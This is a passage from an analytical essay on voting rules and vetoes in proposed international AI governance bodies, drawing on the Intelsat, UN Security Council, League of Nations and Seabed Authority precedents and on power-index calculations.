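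Two years later the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that created Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager. The United States had chosen not to negotiate through the United Nations. It wanted weighted voting to preserve its dominance, and it expected developing countries to favour one vote per nation.

Votes depended on use of the network, which the members first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States made the most international calls, and the formula also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, such as those to Hawaii and Puerto Rico. Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1%. New members would reduce the founders' shares in proportion, but together could never hold more than 17% of the votes. Forethought says this left the United States with at least 50.5%. These figures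 are slightly inconsistent, because reducing 60.1% by 17% leaves 49.9%, and a minimum of 50.5% would require a starting share of about 61%.

For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. On some of these matters, including the budget, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. European governments could therefore delay such a decision, but not permanently block one that the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan all wanted.

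In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. This might mean that the United States took its partners' wishes seriously, or that its partners seldom opposed it when they expected to lose.

European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They accepted temporary American control in return for a promise to renegotiate. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans looked forward to bargaining from a stronger position, and the United States tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. The United States cared most about early decisions, particularly the choice of satellite, and was willing to give up later influence in exchange for influence over them.

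The interim agreements required the United States to convene talks on a permanent arrangement, in which every party would have the right to help determine policy. The first conference met in February 1969. Japan and Australia later proposed a compromise, which a working group turned into a draft during 1970, and delegates agreed on the text in May 1971. The new agreement took effect in February 1973, eight and a half years after the countries signed the interim ones.

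Article IX of the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) limited each member of the Board of Governors to 40% of the votes and divided any excess equally among the other members. The article did not name the United States, so the cap would have applied to any country that came to dominate the system.

The new rules also ended the guaranteed American veto. The governors had to try for unanimity, but if they failed, they could pass a substantive decision in either of two ways. The first required at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, so a single country with 40% could block that route. The second required the support of all but three governors, regardless of their share of the votes. On a board of twenty, seventeen governors could therefore overrule the United States, which needed at least three others on its side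 to be certain of blocking a decision. The treaty also created an assembly in which each country had one vote, but the board kept control of operations. COMSAT lost its guaranteed role, as management passed to Intelsat by 1979.

Intelsat is an example of a leading state agreeing to give up a guaranteed majority, though the United States had less to lose than it might with AGI. Forethought notes that if American dominance in AI grew, the United States might be less willing to trade future influence for early control. Forethought also leaves open whether anyone could enforce such a bargain against a member that had gained a decisive strategic advantage. The 2026 note allows up to five years between AGI and the permanent terms, which may be when one country gains such an advantage.

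The allies have more bargaining power than the Europeans had in 1964, because American AI companies depend on chips made in Taiwan and on Dutch machines for making them. That leverage would be most useful before the project began. After that, the permanent terms might depend heavily on whether the kill switches and divided weights worked.

Intelsat based votes on how much each country used the satellites, so shares could change without a new treaty. The note also drops this feature. Forethought would set the American share at 52%, and that share would not fall automatically if the United States lost its lead or came to use the project's AI less than other countries did.

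### A council of two with mutual vetoes

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's proposal for a halt. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Article I of the draft agreement forbids every party to build it. Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a thousandth of the level at which Forethought's project would require approval. Some models had already exceeded this limit by 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need permission.

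Article III sets up an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The Council would determine policy, adopt the budget and approve challenge inspections of suspected violations. It would also appoint the director-general of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would track AI chips, check how data centres used them and propose changes to the technical rules. Both countries would have to agree to any new Council decision, and each could veto decisions by the Technical Body. Council members would fund the regular budget.

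An organisation that needed the United States and China to agree on every step might react too slowly to a sudden technical advance. The draft therefore lets the director-general immediately change the limits on training, the size of chip cluster that requires monitoring or the boundaries of forbidden research if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it, and either country could block that approval.

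The director-general would have some protection against removal by a single government. The Council could recall the director-general, but this would presumably count as a new decision and so require both countries to agree. But reappointment for a second four-year term would also require both to agree, so a director-general who wanted one would have a reason to avoid offending either.

If the Council deadlocked, the ban on large training runs would remain in force, whereas a deadlock in the UN Security Council usually leaves a country free to continue what it was doing. Each country's veto would therefore help stop the other from loosening the ban.

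But the same limit would become less strict as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after two years, a training run just below the limit could produce a model that would once have needed nine times as much computation. The draft restricts research to slow this improvement. If progress continued anyway, either country could veto a lower limit and so allow more capable models than the limit allowed when it was set.

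Article IV contains another veto, which might matter more from day to day. A developer would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site before starting a training run between the two limits. Either country's inspectors could refuse or demand changes, so the United States could block a Chinese company's project, and either country could block one in France or India. A third country that obtained a Council seat would gain a veto over policy but not over these training runs, because Article IV names the United States and China rather than members of the Council. The parties would have to change the article to give the third country's inspectors that power.

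Under Article III, the Council approves challenge inspections and makes new decisions by consensus. Read by itself, this may let either of the two leading countries, the United States and China, refuse an inspection of its own facilities. However, Scher and colleagues expect both countries to keep watching each other through their own intelligence services as well as relying on the shared inspectors, and cite nuclear arms treaties that left verification to the parties.

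Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for such a small Council. The United States and China lead in AI, so no agreement would work without both, and fewer members could change the rules more quickly. They also think that a coalition led by these two countries could bring in nearly all the others by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, or by imposing sanctions where necessary. The argument depends heavily on this prediction, because most countries would have to accept strict limits while two rivals held all the votes on the Council. The Council could invite other parties to its debates and show them sensitive information, but they would have no vote.

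This agreement would give China the same power as the United States, even though Scher and colleagues think American developers are ahead and acknowledge that the plan would give up that lead. Forethought's design favours the leader much more because the two bodies have different purposes. The United States could try to build AGI without partners, so partners may have to accept its terms. A halt would fail if either country carried on, so it needs China's consent as much as America's.

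The two seats have no end date. Scher and colleagues want the agreement to last until advanced AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They say the Council may expand to include other states with significant power or leverage over AI development, but Article III contains no procedure for adding them. In their commentary, they leave membership to negotiation and expect the outcome to depend on each country's bargaining position.

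Once the agreement was in force, both original members would presumably have to accept any new member, because new decisions require consensus. Each new member would also add a veto, undermining the aim of quick decisions. A country that wanted a seat would therefore do better to demand it before signing.

Scher and colleagues did not expect governments to adopt the agreement soon. In 2025 they thought neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop developing AI, so they also proposed a gradual route starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

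### What governments and companies have put forward

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in late September 2026. *Waico*, an opinion article in The Business Times, describes it as a pragmatic attempt to put guardrails around their technological rivalry. Axios reported that the American announcement included a channel for AI incidents and that the next exchange was due by November.

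As in MIRI's Council, either country in the dialogue can block a joint decision by withholding its agreement. Neither needs a formal veto, because the other cannot outvote it. The dialogue also has no technical body and no authority over other countries. It might help build the confidence that Scher and colleagues want as a first stage, but taking part does not mean that either government has accepted a halt.

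OpenAI supports a broader global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relies on a Bloomberg report. The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses of AI.

American leadership implies some privileged position, but the report mentions no reserved seats, voting shares or vetoes. Leadership could mean hosting meetings and choosing the first agenda, or something like the 52% in Forethought's design. China would probably care a great deal which of these OpenAI meant. The idea does not appear to have led to a draft treaty.

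The United Nations has treated countries more equally. In August 2025 the General Assembly established an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has forty experts who serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The United States and China face the same limit as much smaller countries, and leading companies have no reserved places. The dialogue is open to all UN member states and gives none of them a veto. Equal treatment is easier to accept here than in the other designs because the panel assesses evidence, the dialogue discusses policy, and neither can order a country to do anything.

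China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The Business Times reports that no country from the G7 group of wealthy democracies or the European Union signed.

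Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed the WAICO agreement soon after, on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

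Russia's government has also accepted the agreement. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, on the Russian business site Клерк.ру, gives 26 November as the date the Russian decree took effect. It gives the same date for the agreement itself, so it is unclear whether the organisation legally existed by the start of December or only Russia's acceptance had taken effect. WAICO has nevertheless held a first summit in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

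It is also unclear whether China has a guaranteed role in WAICO's decisions. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The announcements and news reports do not mention weighted votes, permanent seats or vetoes.

China has two practical advantages: it hosts the headquarters in Shanghai, and it is the depositary, the government that keeps the agreement and receives notice when other countries accept it. The depositary's work is mainly administrative, but a host can build close relationships with an organisation's staff. China may not need a special vote, because none of the other members named in these reports has an AI industry of comparable strength. WAICO's planned work is largely sharing technology, coordinating national strategies and running joint projects, so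 members that want Chinese help would have a reason to listen to China even if every country had one vote.

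## How much power a seat or a veto gives

Forethought's AGI project would give the United States 52% of the votes, which on most questions amounts to all of the power, because the other members could not change a result even if they all voted together. Luxembourg also had no power to change results in the Council of the European Economic Community from 1958 to 1972. It had one vote, the other five members had two or four each, and a decision needed twelve. Luxembourg's vote would have mattered only if the others' votes in favour added up to eleven, but they always added up to an even number. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) calls this probably the most famous case of its kind. Luxembourg received a second vote after the 1972 enlargement, according to *Voting in the European Union*.

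In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, Shapley and Shubik (1954) warned that people who redesign a legislature can build in a bias they neither intended nor suspected. They proposed a way to calculate this bias in advance.

### Two ways to count

Suppose members join the supporters of a proposal one at a time. The member who brings the total votes up to the threshold for passing is pivotal. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the fraction of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal.

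Suppose a body has one member with 40 votes and four with 15 each, and decisions need 51. The large member is pivotal if it joins second, third or fourth. It is not pivotal if it joins first, because 40 votes are too few, or last, because the others already have 60. Its index is therefore 3/5, or 60%, and each small member's is 10%.

In general, the index of member i in a body of n members is:

φ(i) = Σ s! (n − s − 1)! / n!

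The sum covers every group of other members that loses without i and wins with i, and s is the size of the group. The factorials count the orders in which the group comes first, then i, then everyone else.

The Banzhaf index ignores order. It starts from η(i), the number of those same groups:

absolute index = η(i) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

normalised index = η(i) / Σ η(j)

The absolute index is the probability that a member's vote decides the result if every other member votes by coin toss. The normalised index rescales the members' scores so that they add up to 100%. In the example, the large member's vote is decisive in 14 of the 16 combinations of the others' votes, and each small member's vote is decisive in 2 of 16. The normalised scores are 64% for the large member and 9% for each small member.

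If the threshold rises from 51 to 67, the large member gains a veto. Its Shapley-Shubik index stays at 60%, but its normalised Banzhaf index falls to 48%, because the member can now block any decision but needs two partners instead of one to pass anything. Leech found the same pattern in the International Monetary Fund, where the United States can block the most important decisions but its power index declines steeply as the threshold rises. Petróczy calculates that a threshold of 58% or 59% would bring the power of the fund's 191 members closest to their shares of the votes.

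James Coleman devised separate measures of a member's power to block decisions and its power to pass them. The power to prevent is the share of winning groups that the member could defeat by leaving. The power to initiate is the share of losing groups that the member could turn into winning ones by joining. At a threshold of 51, the large member scores 87.5% on both. At 67, its power to prevent rises to 100% and its power to initiate falls to 52%.

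### The Security Council

The standard calculation of voting power in the UN Security Council treats a permanent member's abstention as a vote against, although in practice an abstention does not block a resolution. Under this assumption, a resolution needs the votes of all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members.

An elected member is pivotal only if it joins ninth, after all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members. There are 84 ways to choose those three. The eight members who come first can line up in 8! orders and the six who come last in 6!, out of 15! orders for the whole Council:

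84 × 8! × 6! / 15! = 0.0019, or about 0.19%

Together, the ten elected members therefore have about 1.9% of the power. The five permanent members share the remaining 98.1% equally, so each has about 19.6%, or 105 times as much as an elected member.

Under the Banzhaf index, an elected member is decisive in the same 84 groups. A permanent member is decisive whenever the other four permanent members and at least four elected members vote yes, which happens in 848 groups. A permanent member's score is therefore about ten times an elected member's.

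*Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) compares both with the Deegan-Packel index, which counts only winning groups that would lose if any member left, and divides the credit equally within each group. On the Council, every such group consists of all five permanent members and four of the ten elected members. Each elected member therefore belongs to 40% of the groups, so the index gives a permanent member only 2.5 times as much power as an elected one.

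| Measure | Each permanent member | Each elected member |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik | 19.6% | 0.19% |
| Banzhaf, normalised | 16.7% | 1.7% |
| Deegan-Packel | 11.1% | 4.4% |
| Coleman's power to prevent | 100% | 9.9% |
| Coleman's power to initiate | 2.7% | 0.26% |

Abe points out that critics of a voting rule can quote whichever index makes power look most concentrated, while its defenders quote another. The choice of index should depend on what the body does. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) classes Banzhaf's index as a measure of "I-power", a member's influence over the result, and Shapley and Shubik's as a measure of "P-power", a member's expected share of a prize that the winners divide. Banzhaf's index therefore seems better for a board that writes safety rules, while Shapley and Shubik's may suit a project whose members bargain over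 contracts and profits.

Coleman's measures are the most useful for judging a veto. A permanent member of the UN Security Council can defeat any resolution, but fewer than 3% of the vote combinations that fail would pass if it switched its vote to yes. If all fifteen members decided their votes by coin toss, the Council would pass a resolution only 2.6% of the time.

A treaty can create a veto through vote weights alone, without a veto clause. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (2023) shows that the UN Security Council's voting rule is equivalent to giving each permanent member seven votes and each elected member one, and requiring 39 of the 45 votes to pass a decision. Any permanent member can therefore block a decision, because the other fourteen members have only 38 votes. A permanent member has seven times as many votes as an elected member under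 this system, but 105 times as much power on the Shapley-Shubik index. A government reading a draft AI charter would therefore need to calculate the power that the vote weights and threshold give each member, as well as look for a veto clause.

Adding ordinary seats alongside those with vetoes changes little. Until 1965 the UN Security Council had six elected members, and resolutions needed seven votes. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) uses Banzhaf's count to conclude that the enlargement to ten elected members gave them more power. But each elected member's power rose only from 1.59% to 1.65% on the normalised Banzhaf index, and fell from 0.22% to 0.19% on the Shapley-Shubik index. As a group, the elected members gained power on both indices.

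### The votes in Forethought's project

Under a simple majority, both indices give the United States 100% of the power. Forethought's stricter rule for major decisions leaves the allies with some.

While only the founders have votes, a major decision needs the support of the United States and at least five of its eight allies. If members join a coalition one at a time, the United States is pivotal when it joins sixth or later, which covers four of the nine possible positions. It therefore has 44% of the power on the Shapley-Shubik index, and each ally has about 7%. On the normalised Banzhaf index, the United States has 25% and each ally has 9%.

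The allies have that power only because six of the nine founders must agree. The draft treaty omits this requirement, and without it the United States again has 100% of the power.

The separate requirement of two-thirds of the votes might constrain the United States later, once the project had sold more equity. That depends on whether the non-voting equity that companies buy still counts towards the total. Neither the draft treaty nor a footnote to the American share in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* makes this clear.

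If company equity is not counted and no country buys any of the 23% on sale, there are 77 votes in total, provided that the 10% reserved for countries in good standing carries votes. The United States then holds 52 of the 77, or 67.5%, which is enough to meet the two-thirds requirement alone. It would need a partner only if countries bought more than one percentage point of equity. If they bought ten points, it would need six more votes, which four allies could supply if the eight split their 15% equally. If they bought all 23 points, it would need 14.7 more votes, which would require all eight allies unless other countries helped.

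If company equity stays in the count, it works like a permanent vote against every proposal. With companies holding the full 23%, the United States would need 14.7 of the 25 votes held by other countries. The nine founders together have 67% of the equity, barely enough to pass a major decision if everyone else opposed it. If one ally refused, the others would need votes from outside the group.

Defining the total in the treaty could settle this. Restoring the rule that requires the founders' approval would matter more, because it protects the allies however the project counts company equity.

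### A board of twelve and ten

If everyone attends, a version of Thomas's board with twelve independents and ten industry governors needs twelve votes for a simple majority. The independents can pass a proposal without industry only if they all agree. The industry governors need two independents to pass a proposal and only one to block it with an 11–11 tie.

A two-thirds majority is fifteen votes. To pass a rule, the independents then need three industry votes, and industry needs five independent votes. Any eight governors can block a rule, so industry gains a veto even if two of its ten governors vote with the independents. A higher threshold makes it harder for industry to pass weak rules, but it also lets industry block strong ones.

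How much power industry has also depends on who votes together. The table gives the Shapley-Shubik index for the ten industry governors combined:

| How the governors vote | Simple majority (12) | Two-thirds majority (15) |
|---|---|---|
| All separately | 45% | 45% |
| Industry as a bloc, independents separately | 77% | 62% |
| Both groups as blocs | 0% | 50% |

The developers are rivals, so they would probably not vote as a bloc on everything. They have the most reason to vote together on a rule that is expensive for all of them. The independents, who have different backgrounds and no common employer, might well split on the same rule. In that case, ten of the 22 seats could carry about three-quarters of the power.

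Thomas's appointment rule gives industry a more dependable veto. A new independent governor would need the support of six of the ten industry governors, so any five of them, with less than a quarter of the board's seats, could block a candidate they expected to be a strict overseer.

How soon industry governors could end the independent majority by blocking replacements depends on term length. With staggered six-year terms, two independent seats would expire each year. If outgoing governors left on time and five industry governors rejected every replacement, the board would be tied at ten each after a year, and industry would have a majority once a third seat fell empty. The supervisor's veto over candidates would not prevent this, since it can only exclude more people. Requiring the support of four industry governors instead of six would make blocking harder, because seven would then have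 to refuse.

### What the indices leave out

*Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) warns against treating power indices as absolute measures but describes them as far more informative than voting weights. That seems right for the designs above, where the weights alone would not have shown who could pass or block a decision.

Neither index depends on what members want. The Banzhaf index assumes that every combination of votes is equally likely, while the Shapley-Shubik index assumes that every order of joining a coalition is equally likely. Their results can differ greatly in a body with one large member and many small ones. In an example from Petróczy, one member has 20% of the votes, the small members share the rest equally, and decisions need half. With 50 small members, the large one has about 25% of the power on the Shapley-Shubik index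 and 48% on the normalised Banzhaf index. With 300, the Shapley-Shubik figure is still about 25%, but the Banzhaf figure is 99.9%, because hundreds of small members voting at random split so evenly that the large member's 20% nearly always decides the result.

Small countries often vote in groups, and a group could outvote the large member far more often than the Banzhaf index implies, because the index treats each country's vote as an independent coin toss. Petróczy nevertheless prefers the Banzhaf index for the International Monetary Fund, citing Leech's evidence that the Shapley-Shubik index tends to understate the largest member's influence in such bodies. A worldwide AI organisation with weighted votes would probably have a similar structure, so its designers should be wary of relying on any single measure of voting power.

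The founding countries in Forethought's proposal would not vote independently either. If each of the eight allies voted by coin toss, at least five would support an American proposal only 36% of the time. Allies that depend on American security would presumably agree much more often, so the United States would get its way more often than its voting power index suggests.

The indices also measure only the vote on a finished proposal, so they leave out the influence of the people who wrote it. On Thomas's board, technical staff would draft the rules with help from employees seconded by the developers. A company could influence a draft through what those employees know about its models, and might not need to win a vote afterwards. Members can gain similar influence through funding if a body depends on a few of them for its budget. The indices also leave out what happens when members can't agree.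 Both assign the United States and China half the power each on the two-member Council that Scher and colleagues propose, but in a deadlock the ban on large training runs stays in force, which benefits whichever country wants the ban more.

A member may be able to do more damage by leaving than by voting no. The Netherlands would have about 2% of the votes in Forethought's project if the allies split their share equally, but Forethought suggests that countries in the chip supply chain could threaten to withhold the lithography machines needed to make advanced chips, or to supply China instead. It also doubts that the United States would accept shared kill switches. It offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the project's chips and may destroy its own if others break the agreement. That would still let an outvoted government take away part of the computing power the majority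 needed to carry out its decision.

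## Whether guaranteed roles bring the powerful in

A leading state or company will join a governing body if it expects to do at least as well inside as outside. Supporters of guaranteed roles think a reserved seat or a veto can make joining worthwhile. A simple example shows when they are right.

Suppose a leading state values its outside option at 60. Membership is worth 80 to it if decisions go its way and 20 if the other members outvote it. If p is the chance of being outvoted, the expected value of joining is:

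80(1 − p) + 20p = 80 − 60p

This is at least 60 only if p is one third or less, so a state that expects to lose more often stays out.

A veto prevents the other members from imposing anything on the state, although the state may still fail to get the decisions it wants. Suppose the veto raises the state's worst result inside from 20 to 65. Deadlock inside can be better than staying out because members still receive information, trade or other benefits. Joining is now worth 80 − 15p, which is never less than 65, so the state joins however often it expects to disagree with the majority.

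If the state then pulls further ahead in AI, leaving might become worth 85 to it. Staying would be worth only 80 even if it won every vote, so no veto would keep it in.

| Value of staying out | Joins without a veto if its chance of disagreeing with the majority is | Joins with a veto if that chance is |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Anything | Anything |
| 60 | At most 1 in 3 | Anything |
| 70 | At most 1 in 6 | At most 2 in 3 |
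| 85 | Never joins | Never joins |

A veto therefore makes the most difference to states whose alternatives to membership are good but not excellent. Ho and colleagues suggest that the other members can also make staying out less attractive. If trade restrictions cut the value of staying out from 85 to 75, a state with a veto would join if its chance of disagreeing with the majority was at most one in three. Without a veto, that chance would have to be at most one in twelve.

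The example leaves out everyone else's decision about whether to join. *Voting and vetoing* (1996) models bargaining in a committee where only some members have vetoes, and finds that the members without one gain nothing from the committee's decisions. Real bodies are rarely that extreme, but a veto that attracts the leader could still deter countries with decent alternatives from joining.

### Who needs the extra votes

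*Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power* (Macé and Treibich, 2021) works out which voting rules are best when countries or other groups can refuse to cooperate. If everyone were certain to cooperate, the most efficient rule would give each group votes in proportion to its stake in the decisions. When cooperation is voluntary, the best rule gives extra votes to the groups with the least incentive to cooperate. If nobody can enforce the decisions, some groups may need a veto. *Optimal voting rules for international organizations* (Caro-Burnett, 2022) also models an organisation that has to enforce its own rules through repeated cooperation, and applies the model to the United Nations.

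In Macé and Treibich's model, the extra votes go to the most reluctant members, who are not always the most powerful. A small country that makes essential chip equipment and could sell it to anyone might have a better claim to them than a large country that badly needs an agreement. Under the model, states also have a stronger claim to a veto than companies do, because governments can enforce decisions against companies.

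Extra protection also makes decisions harder to reach, however. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, argue that every major voting system is unsatisfactory because it is hard to make decisions efficiently while protecting each member's legitimate interests. A higher threshold makes the majority less likely to exploit a member, but it also requires more members to agree before the body can act. A veto is the extreme case, since nothing can pass without its holder's agreement. In the example, a veto might also reduce the 80 that members hope to gain from cooperation, because a body that rarely decides anything has less to offer.

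### San Francisco and the League of Nations

The 1945 bargain over the veto in San Francisco is the best-known evidence that guaranteed roles bring in the powerful. AMSE (2019), the economics school at Aix-Marseille University, says that the five victors made the veto a condition of taking part and that no agreement would have been possible without it.

In return, the smaller states got a high voting threshold in the UN Security Council. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), they insisted on it so that the permanent members would need support from elected ones. The original rule required seven votes out of eleven, so the five permanent members had to win over two elected members, and any five elected members could block a resolution together. Every state also received an equal vote in the General Assembly, but the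 powerful states expected to lose votes there and made sure its resolutions would not be binding.

All five powers joined, and none has left. This fits the claim that the veto brought them in, but the smaller states accepted the veto without testing whether the powers would have stayed out otherwise. AMSE supports its account with Macé and Treibich's model rather than with records of the negotiations.

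The veto looks less decisive in the case of the League of Nations. The United States would have had a permanent seat on the League's Council and, like every other member, a veto. Although President Woodrow Wilson was the League's leading advocate, the Senate refused to consent to the treaty in 1919 and 1920, and the United States never joined. Many senators objected to Article 10 of the League's Covenant, which they feared would oblige the country to defend other members' borders. A veto on the Council could not remove an obligation already in the treaty.

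Permanent seats and vetoes did not keep Japan, Germany and Italy in the League of Nations. Japan and Germany announced their withdrawal in 1933, and Italy followed in 1937. Some parties of outgoing regimes have also abandoned pacts that guaranteed them a role.

The United States stayed out of the League of Nations but joined the United Nations, though both offered it a veto. The Second World War had probably made staying out look much worse to American politicians, which in the example would mean a lower outside option. The veto was clearly not enough in 1919, but it may still have been necessary in 1945, since senators who worried about foreign commitments would have found the Charter harder to accept without it.

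### The International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining of the ocean floor beyond national waters, under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. In 1994 governments rewrote its rules to attract countries that had stayed out. The preamble to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI* gives "universal participation in the Convention" as an aim. Australia's delegate predicted that the agreement would create the conditions for such participation, according to the UN's *General Assembly Official Records* (1994).

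According to Forethought's overview, the agreement divides the Authority's Council into groups. Four seats go to the largest consumers of the kinds of minerals found on the seabed, four to the largest investors in seabed mining and four to mineral exporters. The rest go mainly to developing countries. The United States could have expected a place among the consumers.

Under the text the UN General Assembly adopted, the Council tries to reach consensus. If that fails, most substantive decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and a majority of any group of members, called a chamber, can block them. The United States would therefore have needed the support of two of the other three large consumers to block a decision through its own chamber. This blocking power is weaker than an individual veto but much stronger than one vote among 36.

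The rules give more protection to companies that want to mine. If the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission recommends an application, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds of the members vote against it, including a majority in every chamber. Two of the four votes in the consumers' chamber can prevent a majority there, so the United States and one partner could have stopped the Council from rejecting any recommended application. If the Council doesn't decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the application is approved. A country that wanted its companies to mine would benefit from this default even if it never won a vote.

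The agreement also dealt with complaints that had little to do with voting. Governments no longer had to fund mining by the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining organisation. Certain companies that had explored the seabed before the Convention took effect could qualify for a contract if their governments certified that the companies had spent at least $30 million on research and exploration.

These changes seemed to work at first. The United States signed the agreement on 29 July 1994, the day after its adoption, and the president sent it to the Senate that autumn (US Senate, *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, 1994). Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom later joined the Convention, but the United States still has not.

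Forethought attributes the American absence to other countries' refusal to accept weighted voting. That seems doubtful, because the American government signed the agreement without weighted voting. Forethought's overview also describes itself as a rough note, took about 20 hours to produce and drew much of its information from conversations with language models. A better explanation is probably the constitutional requirement that two-thirds of the senators voting consent to a treaty. In this case and the League's, a president accepted the terms but the Senate did not.

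The simple model treats a country as one decision-maker, but the condition for joining must hold separately for everyone who can refuse. A guaranteed role might convince a president, who would use it, but not a senator who objects to the treaty itself. A treaty on AI that needed the Senate's consent would face the same difficulty.

American companies also have an alternative to the Authority. Congress passed its own seabed mining law in 1980, fourteen years before the agreement. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which handles them, maintains that mining in international waters is one of the "freedoms of the high seas". *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, by Alberts and Alegría, reports that in a large mining zone between Mexico and Hawaii, the areas companies have requested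 or received from the United States add up to about half the area that the international community has already designated for mining.

The value of this alternative is still untested. Commercial seabed mining had not begun anywhere when Alberts and Alegría wrote. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, said in November that it expected NOAA to decide on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Conservation groups have already sued over an earlier step in the process, claiming that NOAA failed to publish legally required documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

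Other countries can also reduce the value of American permits. Some areas companies want from the United States overlap with areas the Authority has already assigned by contract. The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) warns of growing legal risks for companies that mine under American authority. If those risks deterred investors or buyers, membership would look more attractive, which might do more to bring the United States in than a stronger position on the Council.

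### What leaders gain from being able to leave

A good outside option also gives a state influence over the countries that want it to join. In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued that some states can "go it alone", setting up an arrangement that leaves everyone outside it worse off than before. Other states then join even though they would have preferred that it never existed.

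The founding of the World Trade Organization (WTO) fits this argument. In a passage that Forethought quotes, Posner and Sykes describe how some members of the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), resisted new commitments. The major trading countries withdrew from GATT and signed a new treaty, and anyone who wanted to keep trading with them on the old terms had to sign it too. The major countries got their way without needing a veto because their markets were valuable enough.

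Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, modeled a case in which the other members also have vetoes. In his model, a superpower that can act alone or with an ally can get agreements that the others would veto if it had no alternative, because they prefer a compromise to what it would do without them. The superpower usually has to settle for less than its ideal outcome. If the others are unsure whether it would act alone, the result can be unilateral action that everyone would have preferred to avoid.

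Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013) applied Voeten's model to Syria. The United States had threatened air strikes without the Security Council's approval. It then reached an initial agreement with Russia on removing Syria's chemical weapons, and the two countries planned to put that agreement before the Council. This sequence is what the model predicts, but one case can't show that the threat produced the agreement.

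In the earlier example, a better outside option can make a state less likely to be outvoted. If the other members want to keep the state and know it will leave when it loses more than a third of the votes that matter to it, they have a reason to let it win more often. This gives the state something close to a veto, even without a special rule.

Weaker states can use the same tactic. *Insuring the weak* (Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans) argues that before joining, states that fear being outvoted ask for a right to withdraw. Leaving lawfully does them less harm than breaking a treaty, so their threats to leave are more believable. During the creation of the International Monetary Fund, an adviser to the US State Department wrote that this threat "acts as a brake" on members with many votes.

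Across many international organisations, founding treaties are less likely to include an exit clause if they give every state a veto. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans report in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* that 41% of founding treaties that require unanimity include an exit clause, compared with 57% of those where each state has one vote and the majority decides, and 77% of those where votes are weighted. These are only correlations, but they suggest that founders treat a veto and an exit right as partial substitutes for protecting states' interests.

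The right to leave has sometimes been enough for leading states to join a body without extra votes. Forethought explains that Western powers accepted equal votes in GATT because it was mostly a place to negotiate and they could easily withdraw. GATT was originally part of a plan for a larger International Trade Organization, which never came into being. Forethought attributes that failure to the organization's lack of votes weighted towards Western powers. If that is correct, the same countries rejected equal votes in a body that would have had more authority than GATT and been harder to leave.

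A leader may also have reasons to limit its own power. John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that states that have just won a major war can benefit from restraining themselves through institutions. Weaker states accept the new order more readily if they are less afraid of domination, and the leader can preserve some of its advantages after its power declines. Thompson, in *Coercion Through IOs*, adds that a powerful state can win foreign support by taking its plans to a neutral institution whose members have varied interests. Other governments and their publics can learn something about the state's intentions from such a body's approval. They would learn much less if the state controlled the body, so a guaranteed majority could weaken one reason for joining.

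### Which fears a seat would answer

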